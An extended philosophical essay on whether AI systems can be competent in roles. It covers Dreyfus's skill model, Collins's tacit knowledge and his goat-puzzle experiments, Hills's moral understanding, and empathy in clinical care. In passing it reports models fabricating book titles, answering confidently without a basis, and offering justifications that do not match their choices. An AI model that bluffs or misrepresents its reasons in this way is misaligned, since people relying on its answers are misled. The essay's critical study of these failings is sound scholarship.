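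Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answered that the brothers' book contradicts itself, since it also states that an expert's deliberation doesn't require calculation. De Groot's players searched ahead even in a position that several of them found familiar. Gobet's argument is the stronger one. Fast games show how much a master can do without calculating, but not that calculating adds nothing when there is time for it. Stuart Dreyfus wrote in 2004 that an expert normally "does not even think", which is hard to reconcile with de Groot's results.

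In a related objection, which Gobet summarises, the philosopher Barbara Montero and the chess master C. D. A. Evans argue that experts follow rules consciously and can justify what they do. A strong player may see at once that a sacrifice will lead to checkmate, but can also say which opening the position came from and why the sacrifice works in such positions. John McDowell, another philosopher, objects that even unreflective action involves concepts and reasons, so a person can act for a reason without stopping to consider it.

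Hubert Dreyfus wrote in reply that a chess master may be unable to reconstruct his reasons because there were none. *Dreyfus is right* (Cappuccio, 2023) recounts a 2006 conference where other speakers pointed out that professional skiers often examine and adjust their posture during a run. Dreyfus answered that a skier who does so stops performing as an expert. Cappuccio defends a version of this view, arguing that skill consists entirely of trained habits and that guidance from explicit knowledge makes a performance less skilful.

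This reply risks making the theory true by definition. If any skier who thinks stops being an expert for that moment, no observation of a thinking expert could count against the theory. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) gives a more believable account, in which medical experts handle many tasks without analysis and switch to effortful analysis when a case needs it. The judgement to make that switch is a critical part of their expertise.

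Roles also give a reason to side with Montero and McDowell that chess does not, because a role can require people to explain their decisions. A judge has to give reasons for her ruling, and a clinician has to tell a patient why she won't renew his prescription. Someone who always saw the right answer but could never say why would fail at part of either job. Rousse and Scapini allow for this by distinguishing intuition from judgement, which includes a grasp of why things are going well or badly. They take this notion of judgement from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith.

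The psychologist Anders Ericsson raised a different difficulty, about what kind of experience produces experts. Ericsson (2016) defines deliberate practice as training that a coach or teacher designs for one person to improve particular aspects of performance through repetition and gradual refinement. It requires immediate feedback and considerable effort. On this account, the smooth performance that the Dreyfuses admire is typical of everyday skills, and someone can drive smoothly for thirty years without getting better at it.

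Rousse and Scapini reply that the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Experts in the Dreyfus model also step back and practise with effort when they want to keep learning, so deliberate practice fits within the model. This is partly right, but the two views still conflict over how to treat mistakes. Stuart Dreyfus tells learners to let their mistakes sink in without analysing them, while Ericsson's coach identifies the mistakes and designs exercises to correct them. It matters which of them is right because it is much easier to give a machine well-designed exercises with immediate feedback than to give it a career.

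### The case against machine expertise

Hubert Dreyfus developed his argument against machine expertise long before today's language models. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption, common in early AI research, that people think by applying rules to symbols. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart turned to "expert systems", programs that many people then expected to equal human specialists. To build one, engineers asked a specialist how she made her decisions and wrote her answers into the program as rules.

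As Gobet reports it, the Dreyfus brothers' argument is roughly as follows. Experts respond to whole situations and no longer use rules. When an engineer asks for their rules, they can therefore give, at best, those of someone at the competent stage. A program that runs on those rules can't do better than such a person. It also lacks a body and experience of the situations its rules cover, and the brothers thought that expert knowledge depends on both.

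The conclusion was too strong even for programs of that period. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Deep Blue didn't play the way an expert plays, as a Dreyfusian can point out, but the prediction was about how well such programs would perform.

Today's models learn from examples, not from rules that people write. Dreyfus's argument depended on engineers asking experts for rules that the experts don't use, and building these models doesn't involve that step. He deserves some credit, because AI did much better once researchers stopped trying to write expertise down. But a system that has learned to distinguish enormous numbers of situations without stated rules is more like the expert he described than the novice.

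The claim about emotion is also doubtful. Stuart Dreyfus thought that people seem to need deeply felt reward or remorse to learn from examples without rules. Reinforcement learning also strengthens what worked and weakens what didn't, but it uses a numerical signal, and there is no need to suppose that anything feels remorse. He may still be right about people. A nurse has to learn from a few thousand patients, whereas a model trains on trillions of words, and strong feelings may be how she picks out the cases that matter.

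The point about the body holds in a weaker form. A language model working from a patient's record has only what somebody wrote down, but nurses often act on things that nobody records, such as greyish skin. In Sosa's terms, this is mainly a limit on the system's situation, and cameras and other sensors could remove some of it.

The part of this view that holds up best is the idea that it matters whether the performer cares. Dreyfus quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at winning but "do not give a damn" about it. Someone who cares about a patient checks the record again before going home, or calls the laboratory without being told to. If caring has these effects, researchers should be able to measure them by counting how often a system does such things unprompted. If a system did them as often as a good nurse, a critic would have to argue that patients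 are owed the caring itself.

### Directing work that a machine does

Rousse and Scapini use the Dreyfus model to ask what happens to human experts when AI does much of the work. They argue that expertise is turning into "orchestration", the ability to direct AI systems, judge their output and take responsibility for it, including output the expert couldn't have produced. They compare AI to a lift that lets people reach the upper floors without climbing.

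Their main case is Maya, an accountant with fifteen years' experience at a restaurant chain, whom one of them advised. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT and nothing worked. She made progress when she began asking ChatGPT to teach her the steps and checking its results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She caught it sometimes giving figures for the whole financial year when she had asked for particular days. She also got help from a WhatsApp group, where a financial controller in Mexico City showed her how he had structured his data.

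The story shows that someone can supervise work she couldn't produce, provided she knows what the result should look like. It gives less support to the idea that this takes long experience, because checking a report against the accounts has a definite answer and software could do much of it. Maya is also only one anonymised client, and Scapini works for an AI company. The argument for experience is stronger when there is nothing to check against, as when an auditor has to decide whether correct figures give a misleading picture.

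Rousse and Scapini's account of responsibility doesn't depend on Maya. They argue that an engineer who delivers software promises that it will do what the client needs, that she will help if it breaks, and that she will make amends if the failure is her fault. They leave open whether AI systems will ever manage such relationships convincingly. Either way, they don't want people to hand this responsibility over completely, because clients would then have nobody to complain to.

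They worry about where the next supervisors will come from. Maya could check the machine's work because she had spent fifteen years doing accounts without it. Rousse and Scapini cite early research finding that generative AI reduces employment most at entry level, while senior posts stay comparatively stable, though they note that economists still dispute the explanation. If firms do stop hiring juniors, the damage will take years to appear. A profession that needs eight years to train a senior accountant could halve its intake today and have no shortage of seniors until the 2030s. Each firm also has a reason to let other firms train juniors and to hire the juniors once trained.

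They propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in protected junior posts with real but limited responsibilities. Rather than doing every reconciliation by hand, a trainee accountant would compare the system's output with known examples, hear from a mentor why a particular result is or isn't good enough, and practise finding out what went wrong. She might see far more cases than a traditional apprentice. But on Stuart Dreyfus's account, people get beyond the competent stage by choosing a plan themselves and living with the result. A trainee who spends her days reviewing a machine's plans gets much less practice at this, so the posts would have to let her choose some plans herself, even when the machine would choose better ones.

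## The view that competence depends on belonging to a community

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that people get most of their competence from the groups they belong to, whereas the Dreyfus model traces skill to one person's experience. A junior accountant, for example, gets practice at making choices, but she also hears how senior colleagues talk about a client whose accounts look too tidy and learns which deadlines everyone treats as flexible. Collins says that what a person knows depends on the society around her, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid it is in.

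### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which differ in what keeps people from putting it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because of circumstances. An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that a detail matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of the TEA-laser, a kind of carbon dioxide laser. Many scientists who built one from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor as that group did, upside down and just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low, which turned out to be essential. People could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked, and the explanation became common knowledge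 only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Scientists can describe the mechanics of balance, and engineers can build a machine that uses the description, but a rider can't apply the description fast enough for it to help.

Riding through traffic also takes collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing when a driver's glance means he will give way. These conventions differ between cities and change over time. According to Collins, the group holds this knowledge, and people acquire it only by taking part in the group's life. He thinks this is the kind of tacit knowledge that machines lack.

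He makes a related distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. People can perform mimeomorphic actions, such as a military salute, by repeating the same movement. Polimorphic actions have to change with the social setting. A greeting is polimorphic because a "hello" that is friendly in one place can seem hostile or mad in another. Converting a dose is like a salute, while telling a frightened patient why she can't have her refill is more like a greeting.

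This distinction worked well against older programs that followed fixed rules. Language models do vary their wording with the setting, so Collins's newer criticism is mostly about where they learned to do it.

### Talking like an expert

Someone can talk like an expert without being able to do the expert's work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability "interactional expertise" and contrast it with the "contributory expertise" of practitioners. Collins noticed it in himself while studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated argument about noise with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, in which he claimed that the team hadn't learned enough from a 40-metre prototype to build four-kilometre detectors. Collins had taken his arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist, so the episode shows only that he could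 use them in a technical dispute and leaves open whether he could have come up with them.

The theory behind this separates language from practice. A group must use chairs or lasers to develop its way of talking about them, but one person can learn to understand a practice entirely from the talk of those who do it. Collins imagines a talking lion cub raised among people, which would learn to recognise chairs even though its legs were the wrong shape for sitting. He also cites Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as fluent in speech although she had been almost totally disabled from birth. Hubert Dreyfus interpreted her case differently, arguing that it mattered that she still had a body.

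In its strongest form, the theory predicts that someone who has only talked with practitioners could in principle match them in any test that uses language alone. Collins and Evans didn't really believe this when they began testing it with blind people in 2007, and were surprised not to find where it failed. They now think it needs modifying for some conditions that affect the brain's early development.

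This account is oddly favourable to language models, which have a great deal of language but no practical experience. In the 1990s Collins held that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that the new systems go through something much closer to human socialisation. He still objects that they learn from writing, while specialists learn much of what they know by talking to one another.

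Talking like a surgeon is very different from performing surgery, but the difference is much smaller in roles that people carry out mainly in words and figures. A model that talks like an accountant and can operate the accounting software is already doing a good part of the accountant's work.

### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne, who is a computer scientist, base their case for the importance of talk on a study from 2014. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who attacked the standard design of their detectors. It looked respectable. "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," one of them remarked. But they all declined to follow it up, and Collins put together eight grounds for the decision:

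1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. The style was wrong in ways that are hard to state.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had achieved little in science.
7. The same small circle seemed to write for the journal and cite one another.
8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, of a kind past its sell-by date.

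Collins himself supplied the point about training, and the physicists supplied the other seven. He and Thorne argue that nearly all of these judgements are tacit and that physicists acquire them through conversation in small, closed groups. Models don't take part in those conversations.

A model with a search engine could still make a fair attempt at several items on the list, including the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody would know where to set the limit for self-citation. But the physicists have no stated limit either, and a trained network can learn a fuzzy boundary from examples.

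They also argue that counting how often an idea appears in print would rule out every radical proposal. That is true of a crude count, but dismissing work because one has "never heard of the author" has the same fault, and one physicist acknowledged the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". A count can't easily reproduce the judgment of when to make an exception. When Joe Weber claimed that a certain kind of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, physicists gave him a hearing because he had earned their respect.

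Collins and Thorne's case would be stronger if they had tested whether a model can sort fringe papers from early but promising ones. They report no such trial, so we don't know how much worse than the physicists a model would do.

### Goats after the apocalypse

They did test models on a puzzle. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining box. The contestant should switch, because the first choice wins the car one time in three and the remaining box wins it two times in three.

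In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still advised switching, although the contestant could have seen the car through the doors. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think that either the model had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or its developers had added the answer by hand.

To test this explanation, they needed a twist that nobody had written about. In late April 2025 they told a panel of 20 models that a few survivors of the apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 said yes. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, because it has a two-in-three chance of containing one.

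They put the same question to people, after first explaining the original puzzle and its solution. Of the 14 who replied, they rejected two who gave an answer without an explanation and two who got caught up in disputing the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that the goat was now worth more than the car, and one wanted to take the box with the visible goat. Two had the probabilities wrong, so the people weren't better at the mathematics.

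Rejecting the bare answers favoured the people, since the models gave roughly the same bare "yes". But even if all four rejected replies count as failures, ten of the 14 people noticed the twist and none of the 20 models did, a difference too large to put down to chance. What the models lacked is less clear. Collins and Thorne don't report a follow-up question about which prize a survivor would want, and a model might well have answered that correctly. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it may have been able to reason about the goat but not have tried, which would still be a serious failing in a role.

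Collins and Thorne give two more examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. He told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. It answered 50%, as in the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. He also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal. GPT-4o gave a complicated plan with return trips, taken from the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

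They call this "overshadowing", where the model misses a small change because people have written so much about the standard version. They admit that the apocalypse result could be another case of it. If so, the problem is partly that people have written too much about one version, and it needn't have much to do with belonging to a society. People make such mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on to the ark, although the story is about Noah.

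### What could count against the explanation

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication, and that the cause would be new human writing rather than better reasoning. But a model that reasoned better would also get the puzzle right, so success on the published prompt doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

A more informative result of their own came after ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors. Collins made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Unless somebody had already written about this version of the puzzle, the model had applied a lesson from one puzzle to another, which a teacher would take as a sign of understanding in a student.

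Researchers could test the explanation properly by writing a hundred new twists, keeping them offline and trying them on each new model without web access. If scores rose from 20% to 80% over two years, writing about those particular puzzles couldn't be the reason. Collins and Thorne could answer that the models had learned from human writing about twists in general. But people also learn to reason partly from what others have written, so this answer would no longer be an alternative to the explanation that the models reason better. Collins and Thorne explicitly decline to discuss whether human understanding grows in the same way.

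Another possible test began in spring 2025, when researchers asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism. Every model answered no. The researchers plan to keep asking while the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, sponsors new research on the subject. If the answers change simply because there are many new papers, that supports the researchers' account. If the models reject bad studies however many there are, that counts against the account, although developers intervening by hand could also produce this result.

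How much any of this could refute Collins and Thorne depends on which of their claims is being tested. In places they make the modest and probably true claim that new writing explains some sudden improvements, and they allow that better training also helps. Elsewhere they write that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of question, and that the intelligence is "in the humans, not the LLMs".

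A mathematical result from 2026 is hard to reconcile with these stronger claims. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) describe a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which came out of work with the AI model Fable in July. The conjecture says that if a map made from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map can undo it. The new example meets this condition but has no such inverse, as a brief calculation confirms. Mathematicians had not settled the question, so the model can't have absorbed a settled answer from them.

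Collins and Thorne can reply that they make an exception for "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree so completely on rules and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, and they expect machines to contribute to such fields. The Jacobian conjecture arguably qualifies, because it was an old, precisely stated question with an exact test for a counterexample. But Collins and Thorne would need to say in advance which fields are hypernormal. Otherwise they could apply the label to any field in which AI succeeds.

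An exact check may be the best criterion of competence. Chuma and colleagues describe systems, from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, in which a network proposes moves or proofs and a separate program accepts or rejects them. Reconciling accounts is somewhat similar, but a judge deciding whether a witness is evasive has no such program.

The same paper reports a worry from the mathematician Terence Tao that fits Collins's view better. Solving a problem normally leads to seminars, collaborations and newcomers to the field. Tao observes that AI solutions often come from people who can't answer questions about them, and that these solutions lead to less of this activity. Chuma and colleagues conclude that such results are not rooted in anyone's tacit knowledge. Two of the colleagues work for a company that sells the kind of memory the paper proposes as part of the remedy, but the observation is Tao's.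 His observation suggests that a field needs a community to make use of a proof, even when a machine could find the proof without belonging to one.

### Whether models can have tacit knowledge

Some researchers think language models already have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose a model correctly answers several differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. On Davies's definition, the model has tacit knowledge only if one inner structure produces all the answers, and not if it memorised each answer separately.

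Researchers can look for such a structure by altering it. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the part of an early model, GPT-J, that seemed to hold a particular fact. In one example, they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The model's answers to reworded questions mostly changed to match, while unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. Davies had doubted that neural networks could have this structure, because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that it is enough for similar inputs to have similar representations. She calls the evidence preliminary, partly because a later study found that edits in other places worked about as well.

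This is a good answer to the claim that models only repeat sentences, but not to Collins's argument, because what he calls collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes as the group does. A model could accurately represent how a ward handled emergencies last year and still be wrong about how it handles them now.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, study skills closer to those of an actual role. They gave GPT-4o 320 written exchanges in which a child made a maths mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's alternative, and asked it to work out how the experts think. They then compared the steps it listed with a procedure that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

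People who had never tutored maths then received the experts' procedure, the model's steps, or no guidance. On a ten-point scale that combined usefulness and caring, novices without guidance scored 0.84 below the experts, those with the experts' procedure scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's steps scored about the same as the experts. So the model's steps included something useful that the experts had left out of their procedure.

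The clear gain over the experts' procedure was in how caring the replies were. The steps GPT-4o had extracted told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies from tutors given those steps opened with something like "Good try". GPT-4o also scored the replies, though its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of eight experienced tutors. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tutoring tips from college websites worked about as well overall as the extracted steps, but made the replies less useful.

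Collins can call this relational tacit knowledge, since the experts could have said "praise the effort first" and apparently didn't think to. He has always accepted that people can put such knowledge into words. But the study counts against the simpler argument that a model cannot learn anything experts leave unsaid.

### Learning from talk at work

Collins and Thorne expect models to learn from speech soon, and they imagine placing one among the gravitational-wave physicists to pick up understanding as Collins did over 45 years. They think the model, like Collins, would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before the specialism. They also warn that a model that learned from everybody's talk would lack the protection against nonsense that scientists get by controlling who joins their discussions.

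A system that listened to every handover on a hospital ward would probably learn things that nobody writes in the notes, such as which surgeon calls everything urgent. Taking part involves more than listening, because colleagues also correct a new nurse and decide how far to trust her. They could correct a system as well, and its developers could train it on the corrections. Patients and staff might object to the recording, which is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't show that software could never learn this way. According to Collins's own theory, immersion in talk can give an individual a full understanding of a practice. If he is right about that, models mainly lack access to the right conversations in the right order.

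### The missing childhood

Collins thinks the order of socialisation matters most for morality. He divides socialisation into three stages. In the family, small children learn their native language and a moral code, including the difference between truth and lies. At school they learn to write and begin to join more specialised groups, and in higher education and work they join narrower ones still. A language model starts with an enormous amount of writing and has no equivalent of the family stage. Developers correct its behaviour afterwards, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

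He thinks this explains why models make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had errors in its title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. In his view, it had no moral compass and did not know what truth is. He adds that we should watch who corrects a model, since whoever trains it can also shape what it tells people.

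In June 2026 Collins, Thorne and two co-authors extended the argument by classifying 13 kinds of failure. Three concern a model's inability to reflect on what it knows, four concern how it interacts with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the sources from which models get their information. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), a statement from Thorne's university, explains two of the researchers' terms. Children acquire a "classroom sensibility", which includes a sense of when the evidence is good enough and when to admit uncertainty. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for it.

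Answering without a basis is a fault, and a dangerous one in a nurse. But sorting failures into kinds doesn't establish what causes them. A more ordinary explanation for this one is that raters can reward confident errors during training. Many people with good upbringings also bluff when an exam rewards guessing and doesn't penalize errors. Developers can change what training rewards much more easily than they can raise a model in a family. If a model penalized for bluffing learns to say "I don't know" as reliably as a good nurse does, it will have acquired that habit without a childhood, though it might still not understand why misleading a patient is wrong.

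## The view that competence requires moral understanding

A person can be reliably honest without grasping why honesty matters. Imagine two nurses who never mislead a patient. Anna is honest because a hospital rule requires it, and would follow the opposite rule just as readily. Beth knows that a patient who is misinformed about her illness can't properly make her own decisions about treatment. On the view that competence requires moral understanding, only Beth is fully competent, even if a supervisor who watched them both for a year saw no difference.

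Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Many roles include duties to particular people, such as this patient or that defendant.
2. To carry out these duties well, someone has to act for the right reasons, and not merely do what those reasons recommend.
3. Acting for the right reasons requires moral understanding, and perhaps also concern for the people affected.
4. AI systems have neither.

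If all four are true, an AI system can imitate such a role but can't fill it.

Hardly anyone denies that nurses and judges owe things to particular people. The claim about reasons is easier to dispute, because Anna's patients get the same honest answers as Beth's. But in some roles, acting for the right reasons is part of the duty. Suppose a judge takes a bribe from the side that would have won anyway. Her ruling is correct, yet she has wronged the losing side, who had a right to a decision based on the law and the evidence. Defenders of reliable success can correctly reply that a judge who takes bribes isn't reliable, but the losing side has a complaint about this ruling, not just about the ones she might get wrong later.

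But she owed them a decision on legal grounds. It doesn't follow that she also had to understand why justice matters or feel anything for the people in front of her.

### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills has given a fairly detailed account of moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she asks why it seems fine to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but odd to take the friend's word, without any reasons, that eating them is wrong. If the friend is right, refusing to believe it means turning down knowledge. Hills's answer, which goes back to *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that someone who merely takes the friend's word doesn't understand why eating animals is wrong.

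Let *p* be the claim that it would be wrong to tell a certain patient that her biopsy is routine. Let *q* be the reason, which is that she would then make plans without knowing that her doctor suspects cancer. To understand why *p*, a person must judge that *p* is true and that *q* is why. She must also have six abilities:

- to follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
- to explain it in her own words;
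- to conclude *p* when she learns *q*;
- to draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for instance that it would be wrong not to mention a drug's common side effect;
- to give *q* as the reason when she learns *p*;
- to give the right reason in the similar case.

The abilities that apply to similar cases matter most, since anyone can memorise what to say about biopsies. Hills quotes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism. He could recognise blatant cases of sexism, and could sometimes see a subtler one once somebody had explained it, but he was bad at recognising new ones by himself.

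Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that none of the six abilities requires consciousness, because all of them consist of reasoning and applying concepts. Current language models can produce the explanations, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the marking schemes leading models write for moral dilemmas capture 83–89% of the considerations in human-written ones. New cases are a greater concern. All 20 models in Collins and Thorne's experiment missed a change to the Monty Hall problem, and models might also miss changes to the standard moral dilemmas, since people have written at least as much about those.

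Hills also requires the person to *judge* that *p*, and a sceptic may doubt that a model judges anything. Semler replies that the main theories of belief define it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causes and effects, without reference to feeling. This removes one reason for doubt, but it doesn't establish that any existing model has beliefs as these theories define them.

The more troubling possibility is that a model has the abilities but doesn't use them when it acts. Hills borrows Kant's example of two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the dutiful shopkeeper's action has moral worth, which for Hills means the right action done for the right reasons. A system might explain perfectly why misleading patients is wrong, yet be honest for some unrelated reason or not be honest at all. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*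 (2026) provides some evidence of this gap. It found that some models, like some people, give high-minded justifications that don't match their choices.

### Where a model's moral views come from

Models get their moral views from text and raters' preferences, so one might think that everything they "know" about morality is testimony. If so, a model would be like a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to. Hills thinks the shopkeeper's action is right but lacks moral worth.

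The comparison isn't quite fair to models. Hills says that people usually can't pass on moral understanding by testimony, just as they usually can't pass on know-how that way, and that people develop it through practice. Training on thousands of corrected examples is more like practice than like taking a friend's word. Children also begin by trusting what adults tell them, and we don't count this against them later. The list of six abilities doesn't mention how a person acquired them. A better reason for caution is that a system may have learned to predict what people will say about a case rather than what is right. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to predicting people's answers in mathematics, including their common mistakes.

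Hills presents moral understanding as an ideal, but she thinks some people do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice than to rely on their own understanding. The philosopher Julia Markovits goes further and argues that acting on testimony can have moral worth, just as a patient has a good reason to take a medicine on her doctor's advice. On either view, Hills's ideal is difficult to turn into a minimum standard for a job, since many hospital workers keep confidences because the hospital told them to, and most of them are competent.

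But rules don't cover every case. A patient's teenage daughter asks Anna whether her mother is dying, and the rule against misleading patients doesn't apply to relatives. Beth would have some guidance here, because she knows what the rule is for. Hills counts this among the benefits of moral understanding, which she says lets people make true moral judgements in other circumstances. It is also the best argument for making moral understanding part of role competence, and even someone who cares only about reliable success could accept it.

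The philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience is important for achieving it. Semler reports that Sliwa also accuses such accounts of confusing moral understanding with the ability to put it into words. A nurse may know at once that a joke at a bedside was cruel but be unable to say why. If Sliwa is right, tests that reward explanation underrate people like this nurse and probably overrate language models, which are especially good at explaining.

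### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, from whom Rousse and Scapini took their notion of judgement, thinks AI systems lack something more basic than moral explanations. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, he calls what they do "reckoning", the manipulation of representations they receive as input. Older programs reasoned in many steps from a few precise statements. Deep-learning systems make shallow inferences from huge numbers of weakly related details. This works much better, but Smith still calls it reckoning.

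Smith describes judgement as a seasoned ability to think things through with an open mind, and he holds that it must be held to how the world actually is. If his coffee cup seemed to jump two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it, because he knows that cups don't do that. He would suspect that he had blinked, or that someone had knocked the desk, and try to find the mistake.

A clinician does something similar when a record gives an adult's weight as 7 kilograms. She assumes someone left off a zero and weighs the patient again. Software can also flag the number, and a language model would probably guess the reason. Smith could answer that the model is only comparing one representation with others. That is a fair description of a model that sees only the record, but less so of an AI agent that can order a new measurement and change its plan when the result arrives, because something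 outside its own representations can then correct it.

His other example is why we leave children with adults. A child who has let something terrible happen may protest that he did everything he was told. No list of instructions covers everything that matters, so we want somebody who will notice what the list left out. Anna has the same problem with her rule.

Smith adds that a system with judgement must be vulnerable to real threats and must "give a damn", which Haugeland said chess machines don't do. Smith treats these as one requirement, but they are different. A good judge with a secure post loses nothing by ruling carelessly against a stranger, but she still takes care over the ruling because she cares. "Caring" can mean a steady tendency to look after someone's interests or a feeling about that person. The tendency is what prevents careless rulings, and a system could have it without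 the feeling.

### Whether understanding requires feeling

Understanding moral reasons, feeling concern for people, and being answerable are three different requirements, though critics of AI often treat them as one. It is possible to meet one without meeting all three. A four-year-old who cries because her friend is hurt feels concern, but she has little grasp of moral reasons and nobody would hold her to account as an adult. A company can explain a decision, accept blame and pay compensation, although the company itself, unlike the people in it, feels nothing.

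In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) makes the strongest attempt to tie all three together. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a moral person does, for example by giving to charity and apologising, but has no experiences. Véliz thinks such a creature could do good and harm but could not be a moral agent, and that the same is true of algorithms.

Véliz's main argument is about pain. Suppose someone asks a zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain would move for that reason. Likewise, a robot that offers to carry heavy shopping is following an instruction, since it has no idea what aching arms are like. People imagine the likely effects of an action, and flinch or smile at what they expect. Without feelings, Véliz argues, "values" are only items on a list with numbers attached.

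Véliz requires only some sense of pleasure and pain, not experience of the particular pain in question. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. This concession is sensible, but it weakens her argument. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and it would be harsh to say that none of them could understand why hurting a patient is wrong. Véliz can reply that they have suffered in other ways. But then physical pain is no longer the experience that matters, and she has to explain why grief or embarrassment would teach someone about a crushed foot.

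Semler argues that a being that had never felt anything could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. People understand that it may be wrong to hurt an octopus without having any idea what being an octopus is like. Semler therefore asks defenders of the feeling requirement to explain why such knowledge isn't enough and why a small amount of first-hand suffering would make up the difference. Defenders could answer that only someone who has suffered knows how much pain matters compared with, say, boredom, but much of this is visible in what people will give up to avoid each. Semler admits that the case is partly speculative, because nobody has met a being that understands morality and feels nothing.

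Véliz offers psychopaths as the nearest human parallel to a system that feels nothing. They can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they lack remorse and sympathy, which she thinks makes them unable to appreciate morality. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality well enough but not be moved by it, or that their problem may be poor rational self-control. Psychopaths also have plenty of desires of their own to pursue at other people's expense, whereas a system that felt nothing might, as Semler suggests, have fewer desires about itself than about others.

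Some of what Véliz wrote in 2021 no longer fits the technology. She said that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, but users now routinely change a language model's answer by giving it reasons. She also warned that a machine told never to make people cry would fail to vaccinate children. That objection, like Dreyfus's case against expert systems, applies mainly to hand-written rules. These changes don't affect her deeper claim, because it isn't about behaviour, and a zombie would respond to reasons perfectly.

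### Empathy in the clinic

The claim that competence requires feeling is most plausible in medicine. The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argue that clinical empathy requires experienced emotion, so a system without emotions can't provide it. Their argument depends on distinguishing cognitive empathy, an accurate grasp of what someone else is thinking and feeling, from affective empathy, which means sharing some of the feeling. A model might become very good at cognitive empathy. It might, for example, work out from three short messages that a patient is afraid of dying the way her mother did.

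Whether she needs more than that depends partly on what effect the doctor's feeling has. If being moved by her fear leads the doctor to ask better questions, and she tells him more as a result, a system that asked equally good questions would bring the same benefit. But if she wants somebody to feel something so that she isn't alone with her fear, better questions won't help.

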